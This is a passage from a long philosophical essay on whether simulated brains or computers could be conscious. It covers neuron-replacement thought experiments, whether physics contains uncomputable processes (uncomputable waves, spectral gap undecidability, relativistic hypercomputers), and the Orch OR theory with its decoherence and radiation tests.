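The numbers come from applying the theory's definitions to two circuit diagrams, and nobody has shown that the four units feel anything. A functionalist could also deny that the two systems run the same computation, since most functionalists think the algorithm matters as well as the output. Findlay and colleagues call the systems functionally equivalent, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* says that they share only their outputs, which they produce by different algorithms.

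Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, object to two other steps. The calculation treats the computer's hardware elements as its basic units, but they think a unit could instead be a combination of elements that better reflects how the machine is organised. They also object to the theory's rule that a system can be conscious only at the level of detail at which it is most integrated, though they don't claim to have shown that the rule is false. Without that rule, a simulated brain might have experience at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever the transistors were doing.

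Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects that the theory implies that a simple two-dimensional grid of identical parts is conscious, while the same parts in a line are not. Tononi accepts this. If the theory implies that even an inactive grid has experience, it is hard to be confident in its implication that a computer that talks about its feelings has none. Still, Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that the theory would let engineers build artificial systems with as much consciousness as they liked, because consciousness depends on a system's wiring rather than its program.

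### Lerchner on who does the computing

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that experience, unlike multiplication, can't be produced just by computing it, because a physical system doesn't compute by itself. On his account, a machine's voltages vary continuously, and they become 0s and 1s only because someone, whom he calls a mapmaker, has sorted them into a finite set of meaningful states.

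A circuit's physical behavior doesn't determine which function it computes. For example, a circuit might have a high output voltage only when both of its input voltages are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the circuit computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0 and low means 1, the same circuit computes "or", because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is. But whether you have a headache doesn't depend on how anyone labels the voltages in your head. And if computation requires someone who already has experiences to assign the labels, it can't be what first produced experience.

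This also gives dfranke an answer to the commenters. A poem is a poem only to a reader, and on Lerchner's view the product of two numbers is a product only to someone who interprets the digits. Both survive a change of medium because people treat the two versions as the same, but pain doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

Lerchner doesn't say that only living things can be conscious, but he thinks that if an artificial system ever were, its physical make-up would be responsible, not its program. He works at Google DeepMind but isn't speaking for the company, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). *Computation enables action*, a reply on LessWrong, calls it absurd to say machine consciousness is impossible, since there is nothing magical about brains. Lerchner could agree that brains aren't magical, because he is only ruling out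 consciousness that comes from a program.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner and goes slightly further, claiming that a system instantiates a process only if it contains the same physical process, as a storm contains real pressure differences and moving moisture. On this view, adding detail to a simulation never makes it an instance of what it simulates. This is true of storms, but by the same standard a plastic heart doesn't instantiate pumping unless we first decide that valves and pressure matter and muscle doesn't. We don't know which physical features matter for experience. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that simulated metabolism differs physically from real metabolism, but that this doesn't show that consciousness needs real metabolism.

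The best reply to Lerchner is that what causes what in a circuit doesn't depend on the conventions we use to label its states. Relabelling the voltages turns "and" into "or", but the circuit still responds to interference in exactly the same way. Kanai and Ma build their version of functionalism on this point, holding that a system has a computational structure of its own only if the states in that structure affect how the system reacts when disturbed.

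Their example is a system with two stored bits, x and y, and an input bit. At each step x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input was 1. Kanai and Ma compare three imitations with the same outputs:

- A pair of memory registers that update by the same rule. Holding y at 1 means holding one register at 1.
- A circuit with new components for every step and no loops. Holding y at 1 means interfering with a different component each time.
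- A table that lists the right output for every series of inputs. Nothing in it corresponds to y, unless an observer decides to call something y.

Only the registers share the original's organisation, which anyone could establish by experiment without interpreting the bits. If experience depends on this kind of organisation, a simulation that has it also has the experience. Kanai and Ma admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they leave open whether an ordinary computer running a brain simulation would have the required organisation.

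Lerchner could answer that they have given up on computation and are now talking about physical causes, as he recommends. He would be partly right, since his argument seems to refute the idea that a system is conscious whenever someone can describe it as running the right program. With enough ingenuity, one can describe a rock that way. But his argument doesn't show that experience depends on more than the pattern of causes, and a computer might have that pattern.

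### Replacing neurons one at a time

So far the functionalist has only defended the possibility that a simulation feels something. In 1995 Chalmers gave a positive argument, in which chips gradually replace your neurons. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the old neuron would have done. Suppose that someone whose neurons had all been replaced would feel nothing. Between you and that person is a long series of people, each with one more chip than the last. Experience would then disappear somewhere in the series, even though everyone in it talks and acts as you would.

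The experience might disappear all at once. One chip, perhaps the forty-billionth, would then end a rich conscious life, although the chip before it had made no noticeable difference. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that the laws of nature work like this.

If replacing neurons with chips eliminates experience, but not suddenly, then experience must fade along the way. Chalmers imagines someone partway through this replacement at a basketball game, where the players wear bright red. This person sees only a faint pink and hears the roar of the crowd as a murmur. Yet they sincerely judge that the red is dazzling and the noise deafening, because all the signals that lead to those judgements are the same as before. Though attentive and perfectly rational, they are wrong about almost everything they feel. Chalmers doesn't claim that such a person is logically impossible, but he thinks it much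 more likely that their experience would not fade, and therefore that a person made entirely of chips would feel what you feel.

He has a companion argument against the idea that chips might produce a different experience, such as blue where you see red. A surgeon installs a chip copy of part of your visual system next to the original, with a switch between them. If the chip did produce a different experience, flipping the switch would change what you see from red to blue and back. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of your brain, so you would never notice.

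Searle had considered a similar operation in 1992. In one outcome he described, the patient's experience shrinks while his body behaves normally, and he is horrified to hear his own voice say that he sees a red object. But the horrified thoughts have to happen somewhere, and every part of the brain that could produce them is doing just what it did before. Without the horror, Searle's patient is like Chalmers's, who is calm and doesn't realize that he is wrong about his experience of red.

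People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. However, they have brain damage and walk into furniture, while the people in Chalmers's series pass every test. Searle can accept that such people might exist, but if their reports of pain don't depend on pain, it is hard to say why ours do. This problem, which dfranke also had with the spark plugs, is probably the strongest objection to the view that a perfect simulation of a brain would feel nothing.

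Chalmers's argument doesn't yet apply to an ordinary computer, because the series ends with billions of separate chips wired together like neurons. In the talk *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Koch says that, according to integrated information theory, conventional computers will experience nothing and human-level consciousness requires hardware built like a brain. Someone who holds this theory can therefore agree with Chalmers about the chips while denying that a conventional computer would experience anything.

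The surgeon needs a second series of replacements to get from the chips to a computer. She could replace two neighbouring chips with one processor that calculates what both would have done, then merge those processors in turn, until a single machine runs the whole brain as a program. The signals to the muscles never change. If the theory is right, experience must dwindle or break up somewhere in this second series, and there will again be people who are wrong about what they feel. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses variations of the replacement story against the theory's claim about conventional computers, although he doesn't want to reject the whole theory or defend functionalism in particular.

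### What the chips have to be able to do

Both series depend on the replacements sending the right signals. If a neuron's output is a computable function of its inputs, a fast enough chip can produce it. But if the output depends on an uncomputable function, no chip that only computes can match the neuron on every input it might receive. The chip will send the wrong signal on some inputs, and with enough chips the person may start to behave differently. Someone halfway through the series could truthfully say that the colours were fading, and this would be as believable as the same report from someone with failing eyesight. Chalmers's argument works only because the people in his series can't notice any change, so it doesn't refute Penrose if he is right about the brain.

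The surgeon could instead use chips that contain whatever uncomputable process the neurons use. The first series then still supports the conclusion that experience doesn't depend on living cells. But the second series can't begin, because no ordinary processor can calculate what these chips do. Kanai and Ma allow that if experience depends on uncomputable physics, an ordinary digital computer may fail to reproduce it, while some other artificial device might succeed.

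The chips may have to reproduce more than the signals between neurons. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes a proposal by Milinkovic and Aru that brain processes, from single ion channels to rhythms across the whole brain, depend on one another too closely to be separated cleanly, and that electric fields and drifting chemicals contribute to what the brain does. If so, a chip that copied only a neuron's impulses would leave something out, and the person's behaviour might change. But this is a reason to build better chips or to replace larger pieces of brain. Fields and chemicals make the brain harder to simulate without making it uncomputable, and as long as a machine can compute everything that affects behaviour, Chalmers can repeat his thought experiment with the better parts.

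## Whether the laws of physics contain uncomputable processes

A chip can replace a neuron in Chalmers's thought experiment only if a program can compute what the neuron would have done. The physical Church–Turing thesis implies that some program can always do this to any desired accuracy. Since the thesis covers all physical systems, a counterexample could come from a black hole or a sound wave as well as from a brain.

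### The evidence that physics is computable

The main evidence for the thesis is that nearly all the laws physicists have found are computable. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, regard the thesis as an open empirical question, but they accept that known laws mostly give computable functions. Under such laws, a program given enough digits of a system's present state can calculate a later state to any requested precision.

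The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has objected that if physical quantities vary continuously, most of them have uncomputable values. Most physical processes would then turn one uncomputable number into another, which he thinks no Turing machine can do. But when two voltages add together, a program can find the sum to five decimal places from only six or seven places of each voltage, and it makes no difference whether another program could have generated those digits. Copeland and Shagrir therefore count addition as computable even when the numbers being added are uncomputable.

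In 1980 Gandy proved that a large class of machines cannot compute anything a Turing machine can't. These machines work in discrete steps and consist of separate parts of finitely many kinds. The parts have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed, so only a limited number of neighbours can affect a part in one step. A finite table can therefore list what each kind of part does next in every possible situation. A Turing machine can apply the table to one part at a time, even if the original machine changes many parts at once. Gandy's theorem covers ordinary digital computers but not devices whose quantities vary continuously, and nobody knows whether nature meets his conditions at the smallest scales.

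In 1985, Deutsch proposed a principle for all of physics: a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A Turing machine can't do this for systems that vary continuously, so he described a universal quantum computer and argued that it might be able to.

A Turing machine can compute every function that a quantum computer can. The state of *n* qubits is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, which determine the probability of each possible measurement result. Each operation replaces every amplitude with a weighted sum of the amplitudes. A Turing machine can store the amplitudes to as many decimal places as it needs and do the same arithmetic. For 300 qubits, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could carry out that calculation, but the definition of a computable function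 puts no limit on time or memory.

Aaronson thinks gravity strengthens the case that a computer can simulate physics. Thought experiments about black holes suggest that a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, perhaps 10⁶⁹ qubits for each square metre of its surface. If that is right, and the force driving the expansion of the universe stays constant, then about 10¹²² qubits describe everything we can observe. An ordinary computer could simulate them to high precision in roughly 2 to the power 10¹²² steps. He grants that this depends on how far one trusts current ideas about quantum gravity.

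All this evidence comes from theories, and measurements alone could never settle the question. An experiment gives finitely many results, however long it runs, and a program can reproduce any finite list of results by storing it. Physicists would have good reason to believe in an uncomputable process only if a well-tested theory required one. Several mathematical results seem to show that one already does.

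### An uncomputable wave

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the wave equation, which describes sound and light, can turn a computable wave into an uncomputable one. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) gives a precise version of the result, in which a program can compute the height of the initial wave everywhere, but the height at a particular point and later time is an uncomputable number.

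We can build a wave like this from the number K in the first section, which has a 1 in each decimal place where the corresponding program stops and a 0 in the others. Imagine a spherical wave that starts at rest and then travels one unit of distance per unit of time.

1. Run all the programs in rotation and note each one that stops. Suppose that the *n*th program to stop corresponds to decimal place *a* of K.
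2. For each of these programs, add a ripple to the initial wave at distance 1 from the centre. Make the ripple less than 10⁻ⁿ high, with height zero and slope 10⁻ᵃ at exactly distance 1.
3. A program can compute the height of the initial wave anywhere. Once it has found the first twenty programs that stop, all the remaining ripples together are less than 10⁻²⁰ high.
4. No program can compute the slope at distance 1. A program may run for ages before it stops and still correspond to an early decimal place, so its ripple is minute but fairly steep. The slopes add up to K.
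5. According to the wave equation, the height at the centre at time *t* is *f*(*t*) + *t* × *f*′(*t*), where *f* is the initial height at that distance from the centre and *f*′ is the slope. At time 1 this is 0 + K, so the height at the centre is K.

The uncomputable number K was in the slope of the wave from the start. The wave carries it to the centre, where it appears as a height, so the wave equation hasn't created it.

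*Non-computable waves* (Weihrauch, 2000) considers three ways of using such a wave to compute something a Turing machine can't. First, an experimenter could try to set up the initial wave exactly, but no finite number of measurements can guarantee that infinitely many details are right. Second, she could set up a series of waves whose heights get closer and closer to the right ones. But two waves can have almost the same heights and very different slopes, so her results at the centre may not converge. Third, she could make the slopes get closer and closer to the right ones too, and then her results would converge on the uncomputable wave. But she would need to know the slopes beforehand, and no program can compute them.

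Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved that a Turing machine can compute the later wave if its input includes the slopes as well as the heights. According to nLab's *computable physics*, they argue that Pour-El and Richards used the wrong notion of computability for physics, and that the apparent violation disappears with the right one. Zhong has also proved that a Turing machine can compute how a single particle's quantum state changes under the Schrödinger equation.

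The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, whom Copeland and Shagrir quote, replied more simply that such a complicated initial wave is unlikely to occur naturally and that physicists never measure anything beyond a few decimal places. Sound waves can't have ripples finer than the gaps between air molecules. But Pitowsky also thought the theorem showed that physical processes need not preserve computability. He was right if we describe a wave by its heights alone, but a simulation that also receives the slopes can compute the wave's evolution.

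### An undecidable future and a computable next step

Most of the other results are about whether a system will ever do something, rather than what it will do at a given time. Suppose a computer with unlimited memory can run any program, and turns on a lamp when the program stops. Each step consists of reading one instruction and changing a few bits, so for any program we can work through a million steps and see whether the lamp is on by then. But no algorithm can determine for every program whether the lamp will ever come on, because that would solve the halting problem.

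If the lamp were rewired to show at step *n* whether the *n*th program on a list of all programs ever stops, no Turing machine could simulate the computer. Any simulation would show the lamp in the wrong state at some particular step or get stuck before reaching it. The rewired computer would therefore violate the physical Church–Turing thesis, while the original does not, even though its future is undecidable.

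Copeland and Shagrir use the name "super-bold" for the stronger thesis that every question about the behaviour of a physical system is decidable. They take two examples from Pitowsky, who asked whether the solar system is stable and whether a system's motion will repeat itself. Both questions are about all future times. If no algorithm could answer questions like these in general, the super-bold thesis would be false, but a computer might still be able to predict where every planet will be on any given date.

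In 1990 Cristopher Moore designed an arrangement of flat and curved mirrors in which the position of a bouncing particle encodes the tape of a universal Turing machine. No algorithm can decide, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever enter a certain region, but a program can compute the particle's path from one bounce to the next. The mirrors would have to be impossibly accurate, because the particle's position has to encode a tape of any length. Errors double with each bounce, so predicting the position after a thousand bounces takes about a thousand binary digits of the starting position.

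*Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) reviews many results of this kind. One is that, for an idealised fluid with no viscosity, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether a speck carried by the flow will ever reach a given region. *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) argues that uncomputability must be ubiquitous in physical law, because even quite simple physical systems can act as computers. But acting as a computer doesn't by itself make a system impossible for a Turing machine to simulate, since Turing machines are computers too and one can simulate another.

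### The spectral gap

The most famous undecidability result in physics concerns the spectral gap, which is the extra energy a quantum system needs to move from its lowest possible energy to the next level. The gap determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures.

In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) study square grids of identical particles that interact only with their neighbours. They ask what happens to the gap between the lowest energy level and the next as the grid grows without limit. The system is gapped if the gap always stays above some fixed size, and gapless if the energy levels merge into a continuous range just above the lowest one.

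For each number *n*, Cubitt and colleagues define interactions that make the system gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on input *n*, and gapless if it doesn't. The proof has three main parts:

- The interactions force the particles into a pattern of interlocking squares of larger and larger sizes, like tiles that fit together only in a pattern that never repeats.
- Along one edge of each square, the lowest-energy state contains a record of the Turing machine's computation. Larger squares give the machine a longer tape and more time.
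- If the machine halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy. The number of these squares grows with the grid, so their contributions add up and open a gap.

An algorithm that could always tell from the interactions whether such a system was gapped would therefore solve the halting problem.

The spectral gap proof needs an infinitely large grid. A computer can calculate the gap of any finite grid, although even a small one may take too long in practice. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the proof, say that every undecidable problem must involve an infinity somewhere, whether of particles, cases or digits. They think undecidability is more a feature of the idealised model than of the physical system it describes.

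The result still has consequences for finite systems. A grid may look gapless at every size anyone has studied and then suddenly develop a gap at a larger size, and no program can calculate that size from the interactions in every case. Physicists who extrapolate from small samples to large ones could therefore be badly wrong. But a sufficiently powerful computer could still simulate a sample of any given size.

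Cubitt and colleagues admit that their models are highly artificial. Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and the team didn't know whether the result would still hold after small changes to the interactions. In 2020 Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and two others proved a similar theorem for particles in a line. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that this version is extremely fragile.

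In the one-dimensional system, markers divide the line into segments. Each marker adds half a unit of energy, and each segment lowers the energy by half a unit plus a tiny bonus. For a segment of length *w*, the basic bonus is less than 1/2^(2ʷ), so a segment of only ten particles already has a bonus of less than 1/2¹⁰²⁴. If each marker adds even slightly more than half a unit, the excess outweighs the bonus for every segment beyond a certain length. Computations that need longer segments no longer affect the gap, so a program can decide whether the system is gapped by checking lines up to that length.

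Castilla-Castellano and Lucia leave open whether the two-dimensional result is fragile too. The result relies on a rigid pattern of tiles, and they don't expect such a simple change to disrupt that pattern. Even if the result isn't fragile, it needs an infinite grid. *Undecidability in Spacetime Geometry via the AdS/CFT Correspondence* (2026) uses the same construction to find undecidable questions about the geometry of spacetime, and also relies on an infinite limit.

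### Does undecidability show that the universe is not a simulation?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from results like these. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, with axioms and mechanical rules of inference, from which spacetime is supposed to emerge. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove every truth it can express.

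Faizal and colleagues therefore add a truth predicate, a symbol T that applies to true statements, including some that the original system can't prove. They stipulate that no program can list all the statements to which T applies. They think this larger theory produces the universe, while a computer simulation could reproduce only the algorithmic part. They conclude that the universe is "definitely not a simulation".

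In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment on their paper, Redden (2025) replies that they confuse proving facts about a system with running it. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of live and dead squares. At each step, a live square survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead square comes to life if it has exactly three. Some patterns work as universal computers, so no algorithm can decide for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. Yet any laptop can run the game, because a square's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours.

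Redden concludes that Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that getting from one state of nature to the next requires solving an undecidable problem. The two lamps differ in this respect, and I think that difference defeats the inference from undecidability.

Redden is wrong to write that no hypercomputer has proved physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis". The original thesis is about what people can compute with pencil and paper, and the physical thesis is the one in dispute.

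Faizal and colleagues also suggest that T operates in nature, perhaps by making quantum states collapse, which would make part of the physical process itself uncomputable. But T is uncomputable only because they defined it that way. The undecidable properties they cite as empirical support don't provide any, because nobody has measured the spectral gap of an infinite grid, and the gap of a finite grid is computable.

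They rely partly on the false claim that a formal system can't decide any statement whose shortest description exceeds a certain length. Ordinary arithmetic proves that *n* = *n* for every number *n*, including numbers with a billion random digits. The theorem they cite, by Gregory Chaitin, applies only to statements that a particular string has no short description.

### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

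A machine that completed infinitely many steps in a finite time would be a counterexample to the physical Church–Turing thesis. The accelerating machine in the first section does this by taking half as long for each step as for the one before. If its first step takes a second, its 145th must take less than 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which is shorter than the Planck time. Present theories of space and time are not expected to work below that scale. Aaronson adds that some apparently possible hypercomputers would need so much energy in so small a region that they would collapse into black holes.

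Relativity suggests a way to get the same result without speeding up the computer. Two clocks can measure very different times between the same two meetings, depending on how they move and on the gravity around them. In a 1987 lecture, Pitowsky imagined a mathematician who goes into orbit while his students, and then their students, search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, then unproved. With extreme enough acceleration, endless generations could work on the problem while only a finite time passed for him.

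General relativity also allows Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, in which a traveller can receive signals from the whole of a computer's endless future within a finite time on her own clock. Copeland and Shagrir describe how she could use such a spacetime to find values of the halting function. She sends a program to the computer, which runs it and signals back only if the program stops. If no signal has arrived after an hour on her clock, she knows that the program never stops.

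Every step the computer takes is computable, but the traveller's answer is uncomputable because infinitely many of those steps can affect it before her hour is up. So a system can have computable rules for each step and still violate the thesis, if it can physically take infinitely many steps before some definite moment.

István Németi and his colleagues think that a huge, slowly rotating black hole might provide a suitable spacetime. John Earman and John Norton pointed out that signals would gain so much energy on the way that they might destroy the traveller, and several people have proposed ways to prevent this. The computer would also need unlimited memory, and so perhaps unlimited matter and energy, and it could never break down. General relativity may permit all this, but it leaves out quantum effects, and nobody knows whether a complete theory of gravity would permit it too.

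### Quantum randomness

Quantum theory often gives the probabilities of measurement results without determining which result will occur. If the results are truly random, an endless series of them is uncomputable. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the physical Church–Turing thesis is false if the universe permits both genuine randomness and infinite memory. Any finite series is computable, so their argument needs a source that can produce random results forever.

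Whether randomness violates the thesis also depends on what a simulation has to reproduce. Aaronson's version of the thesis only requires a Turing machine to simulate a process "at least probabilistically". A program can use quantum theory to calculate the probability of each result and, if it is given random digits, can produce results with those probabilities. This standard seems fair, because even a second system prepared in exactly the same way would not repeat the first one's results.

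A random source is also useless as a hypercomputer because, as with Muraleedharan's device, nobody can choose which digits it produces. Copeland and Shagrir disagree about what to call a computer with a random source. Copeland thinks it can compute something that no Turing machine can, but Shagrir denies that it computes the random sequence.

Quantum results might look random but follow a hidden rule. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe a 2017 theorem by Ariel Bendersky and others about pairs of particles that experimenters measure far apart. If a hidden rule determined all the results, and nobody could use the particles to send messages faster than light, the rule would have to be uncomputable.

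This is one of the better reasons to take uncomputable physics seriously, but it applies only to people who reject the idea that measurement results are genuinely random. Aaronson argues that a computable rule would need faster-than-light communication to coordinate the results of distant measurements, which would contradict most of physics, and he takes this as very strong evidence that the randomness is real. Even if a hidden uncomputable rule determined the results, they would still look random to us, so we couldn't use them to compute the halting function.

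### Missing methods

A process can also seem uncomputable because nobody has yet found a good way to simulate it. The physicist David Tong argued in a lecture that the universe can't be a computer simulation because of a problem with chiral fermions. Fermions are the family of particles that includes electrons and quarks, and a theory is chiral if it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. The Standard Model, physicists' best theory of particles, is chiral because the weak nuclear force acts preferentially on left-handed particles, as Chien-Shiung Wu's work showed in 1956.

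To simulate a quantum field, physicists often replace continuous space with a grid of points and then make the grid finer. When they try this with chiral fermions, each particle acquires an otherwise identical partner of the opposite handedness. The partners remain however fine the grid becomes, so the simulation is no longer chiral.

According to Aaronson, Tong called his own claim "clickbait". Tong has also helped develop ways around the problem. One method adds a dimension of space to the simulation. The theory in this larger space isn't chiral, but its boundaries behave more like a chiral theory the further apart they are. When Aaronson wrote about this in early 2024, nobody had proved that any of these methods always worked, but some experts thought a convincing simulation of the full Standard Model might be within reach.

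To show that chiral fermions are uncomputable, someone would have to prove that no method can simulate them, with or without a grid. That claim is hard even to state precisely, because physicists don't have a complete mathematical definition of the Standard Model.

Quantum gravity presents a similar problem. One proposed way of calculating its predictions adds up contributions from all possible four-dimensional spaces, but no algorithm can always tell whether two such spaces have the same basic shape. Robert Geroch and James Hartle suggested in 1986 that the theory's predictions might therefore be uncomputable. According to Aaronson, Penrose always cites their paper when asked what uncomputable physics could look like. But the paper concerns only one way of calculating in an unfinished theory. Mateus Araújo, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, considered the difficulty good evidence that physicists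 will end up calculating the predictions another way.

Geroch and Hartle thought that physicists could accept an uncomputable theory, much as mathematicians accept that no algorithm solves certain problems. Such a theory could still make definite predictions, some of them testable. But calculating a prediction to a few more decimal places might require a new mathematical idea rather than more computer time.

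No tested theory is known to contain uncomputable processes, which is a good reason to expect the behavior of ordinary matter to be computable. The reason is weaker where quantum effects and gravity are both important, because physicists have no tested theory that combines them. Penrose expects such a theory to include the uncomputable process he proposes.

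## Whether the brain uses uncomputable physics

Even if a future theory of gravity contains an uncomputable process, that process might play no part in the brain. Most people who deny that computers could be conscious never name a physical property that would make brains different from every existing computer. Aaronson disagrees with Penrose about Gödel, physics and neuroscience, but admires him for trying to name one. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed such a property in the mid-1990s, in a theory they call orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

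### How the theory works

A quantum system can be in a superposition of two states, such as an atom being in one place and being in another. The Schrödinger equation describes how a superposition changes over time, but it never selects one of the two states, although anyone who looks for the atom finds it in one place. According to Aaronson, Penrose thinks that quantum theory as it stands implies that both results happen, in different branches of reality. Penrose finds this absurd and concludes that the theory is incomplete. He proposes that gravity makes superpositions collapse into one state. This is called "objective reduction" because "reduction" is another word for collapse and "objective" means that it doesn't need an observer.

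Hameroff suggested that the important collapses happen in microtubules, which are hollow tubes inside cells, about 25 nanometres wide. Their walls consist of a protein called tubulin. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, propose that quantum processes in microtubules help regulate the activity of neurons. The theory has five steps:

1. A tubulin enters a superposition of two states, in which its atomic nuclei have slightly different positions.
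2. Many tubulins become entangled, so that they share one superposition, which can extend across thousands of neurons.
3. Mass curves spacetime, so the two arrangements of mass correspond to two different curvatures. Penrose thinks that a superposition of curvatures is unstable.
4. After a certain time the superposition collapses, and a moment of experience occurs.
5. The resulting tubulin states influence how the neurons fire, and a new superposition begins to form.

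Collapses of this kind would also happen outside brains. Hameroff and Penrose think only collapses "orchestrated" by biology amount to consciousness like ours.

### Working out a collapse time

The superposition lasts for a time of about

t = ħ/E_G,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. To find E_G, subtract one of the two mass distributions from the other and calculate the gravitational self-energy of the difference. This is roughly the energy it would take to pull two real copies of the object apart against their gravity, starting from the same position. More mass in superposition means a larger E_G and a faster collapse.

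*Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (McQueen, 2023) explains how Hameroff and Penrose originally applied the formula. They set t at 25 milliseconds, because the brain activity most closely associated with consciousness often repeats about 40 times a second. E_G is then 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ divided by 0.025, or about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. They assumed the two positions of each nucleus are about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart, which is the radius of a carbon nucleus. About 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins must then take part to reach the required energy. A neuron contains roughly 10⁹ tubulins, so if one in a thousand takes part, the superposition involves about 20,000 neurons.

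Hameroff and Penrose took the 25 milliseconds from brain recordings and calculated how many tubulins it would require, so the theory doesn't predict it. On the same assumptions, doubling the number of tubulins halves the collapse time, and a single tubulin would stay in superposition for about sixteen years.

### The assumption that collapse is uncomputable

A program can calculate E_G and divide ħ by it to get the approximate time of the collapse, but this doesn't determine which state results. In ordinary quantum theory the result is random, with probabilities that a program can calculate. The physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at the same formula for the lifetime of a superposition, and the collapses in his model are random too. Someone could therefore believe that gravity causes collapse, that it does so in microtubules and that each collapse is a moment of experience, and still think that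 a computer with a source of random digits could simulate the process.

Penrose also assumes that the result of collapse is neither random nor the output of any algorithm. In their review *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) trace this assumption to his argument from Gödel's theorem. Penrose believes that mathematical insight is uncomputable, and he sees room for an uncomputable process in the physics of collapse. If his argument about insight fails, the gravitational formula gives no independent reason to think that collapse is uncomputable. He hasn't said which uncomputable function determines the result, and McQueen notes that his account of collapse still lacks exact mathematical details.

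The assumption also seems to require a departure from ordinary quantum probabilities. Suppose that the microtubules of a mathematician encode a program, and that they usually collapse one way if the program halts and the other way if it doesn't. A Turing machine can calculate the quantum probability of each result from the encoding. If the correct result were always more probable by a clear margin, the Turing machine could solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. For some programs, then, the microtubules would usually have to collapse to the correct result even though quantum theory doesn't make it clearly more probable. In principle, physicists could look for this discrepancy.

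### Whether superpositions could last long enough

Quantum computers need isolation because contact with the environment destroys the interference between superposed states, a process called decoherence. Brains are warm and wet, and water molecules and ions constantly collide with the microtubules. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The original version of Orch OR requires a superposition to last 250 billion times longer.

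Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different kind of superposition from the one in the theory. They calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least 250 times too short, but argued that a microtubule's surroundings could shield it and extend the time further. *Implications for cognitive quantum computation and decoherence limits* (2006) also describes this reply. Ma and Wang give the recalculated time as 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, but this must be a mistake, because it is a thousand times shorter than Tegmark's estimate and would strengthen his objection.

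In 2014, after Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group reported that microtubules oscillate at frequencies from thousands to trillions of times a second, Hameroff and Penrose adopted a much faster collapse time of 10⁻⁷ seconds. This makes decoherence less of a problem, but a faster collapse requires far more mass in superposition. Ma and Wang estimate that it would take about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in ten thousand of all those in the brain.

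Making the collapses even faster would not reconcile the theory with Tegmark's estimate. With the original separation between the nuclei, even a superposition of all the brain's roughly 10¹⁹ tubulins would take about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds to collapse, 500 times longer than Tegmark allows. Ma and Wang suggest that collapses could also happen trillions of times a second, but this would require more tubulins than the brain has, unless the nuclei were further apart.

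Ten million collapses a second is also much faster than anything we notice. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that slower rhythms arise as beats between microtubules with slightly different frequencies, just as two nearly identical musical notes produce a slow throb. Oscillations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second would give a beat of 40 a second. This could explain the rhythm of brain recordings, but if each collapse is a moment of experience, it doesn't explain why experience would follow the beats.

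Some experiments have found quantum effects in microtubules. Ma and Wang describe one in which a quantum state lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds. In another, energy from absorbed light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along the microtubule, which Ma and Wang think is too far for ordinary hopping between molecules to explain easily. A third found that networks of tryptophan, one of the building blocks of tubulin, can emit light collectively. These results weaken the claim that quantum effects cannot matter in such a messy environment. But most come from microtubules outside living brains, and they concern light and electrons, so they don't show that nuclei can be in two places at once across 10¹⁵ tubulins.

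### Searching for radiation from collapse

If a collapse suddenly gives a particle a more definite position, its momentum becomes less definite because of the uncertainty principle. The particle is likely to receive a small kick, and charged particles emit radiation when they accelerate. Many collapse theories therefore predict that ordinary matter emits faint radiation.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, including Diósi, looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where a mountain blocks most cosmic rays (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021). Diósi's model spreads each particle's mass over a length, R₀, and a smaller R₀ gives faster collapses and more radiation. The team's measurements implied that R₀ is at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which is roughly the size of an atom and about ten times the value they derived from Penrose's ideas. They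 concluded that Penrose's proposal is ruled out "in the present formulation".

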